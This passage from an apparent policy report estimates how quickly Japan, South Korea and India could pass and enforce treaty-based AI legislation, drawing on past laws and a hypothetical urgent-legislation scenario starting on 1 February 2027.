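The lower figures for Japan come from the AI Promotion Act. Its expert study group began work in August 2024, the Cabinet approved the bill on 28 February 2025, the Diet passed it three months later, and it took full effect on 1 September. The act placed no enforceable duties on companies, so officials had few details to settle. A 2025 law on active cyber defence, which lets officials disable servers used in attacks, takes much longer to prepare and is not due to be fully in operation until 2027.

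South Korea's lower estimate for passing a bill is based on the AI Basic Act, which the Assembly passed a month after merging the earlier bills. That act then took 13 months to come into force, compared with three months for the special act on American investment. The upper estimate for drafting is based on the ministry's revision of the AI Basic Act, which is still unfinished after about nine months.

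India's upper figure for the last step comes from its data protection law, which will have taken 45 months to come fully into force. The government issued the main rules only in November 2025. The table does not allow for a complete restart of drafting, as happened when the government withdrew an earlier data protection bill in 2022, or for a delay as long as the 58 months India took to bring its chemical weapons statute into force.

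The ranges overlap too much to support a firm ranking. South Korea has the shortest total time because it can amend the AI Basic Act. Japan could finish almost as soon if ministers added the agreement's duties to the bill they are already preparing.

### Urgent legislation with a willing majority

| Step (estimates in days) | Japan | South Korea | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 14 to 30 | 14 to 30 | 7 to 30 |
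| Pass the bill or issue an ordinance | 3 to 21 | 7 to 30 | 1 to 7 |
| Promulgate and write delegated rules | 1 to 30 | 5 to 90 | 0 to 30 |
| Total | 18 to 81 | 26 to 150 | 8 to 67 |
| Extra time if the upper house refuses to vote | Up to 60 | Not applicable | Not applicable to an ordinance |

Japan's best precedents come from the Covid-19 pandemic. On 10 March 2020 the Cabinet approved a bill to extend an influenza law to the new virus. The Diet passed it on 13 March, and it took effect the next day. The 2021 amendment that let governors order businesses to close is more like duty 5. The Cabinet approved it on 22 January, and it took effect 22 days later, on 13 February. The government won opposition support partly by replacing criminal penalties with administrative fines, a compromise it might have to repeat for AI.

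South Korea also legislated quickly in the pandemic. The Assembly strengthened its infectious disease laws on 26 February 2020, 37 days after the first confirmed case. Heavier penalties for breaking quarantine took effect on 5 April, 76 days after that case. The upper estimate of 90 days for delegated rules is based on the wait for the investment act's enforcement decree.

India could act fastest, since its ban on electronic cigarettes went from the Cabinet to the President in one day. India can also move quickly when Parliament is sitting. In August 2025, a bill banning online games played for money passed both houses in two days, and the President gave assent on the third. In December 2025, the SHANTI Act on nuclear power took five days from introduction to assent.

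Such speed leaves little time to find mistakes and does not guarantee that a law will work at once. For example, the ministry did not publish draft rules for the gaming act until October. An urgent AI statute could avoid this delay by stating the 10^26 threshold, the 72-hour deadline, the responsible official and the penalties in its own text.

The treaty need not slow any of the three governments. The Diet or the National Assembly could approve it alongside the bill, and India's Cabinet could approve ratification and the ordinance at the same meeting. A government could also enforce the statute before the treaty had enough ratifications to enter into force, as Japan did when it controlled sarin two years before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect.

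### A decision on 1 February 2027

Suppose a serious AI incident leads all three governments to begin urgent legislation on 1 February 2027.

Japan's Diet would probably be in session, but ministers would be busy with the budget. On the estimates above, duties would take effect in Japan between 19 February and 23 April. If the upper house refused to vote, the latest date would move to 22 June. South Korea could convene the Assembly at once and finish between 27 February and 1 July, depending mostly on the enforcement decree.

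India would have trouble using its fastest tool, an ordinance, because Parliament normally begins its budget session around that date. If ministers had a bill ready within a week, both houses could pass it before the mid-session break, and it could bind developers by mid-February. If they needed a month, they would probably have to wait for Parliament to return in March, and the rules might not be ready until mid-April. If the same incident happened in May or October, Parliament would be out of session, and the government could issue an ordinance as soon as it had a text.

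Duty 3 would take longer than these dates suggest, even if each statute gave international inspectors a power of entry. The parties would first have to create an inspectorate, agree on its methods and hire people who understand large computer clusters. For chemical weapons, a preparatory commission worked on such questions for more than four years before the OPCW could send out its first inspectors.
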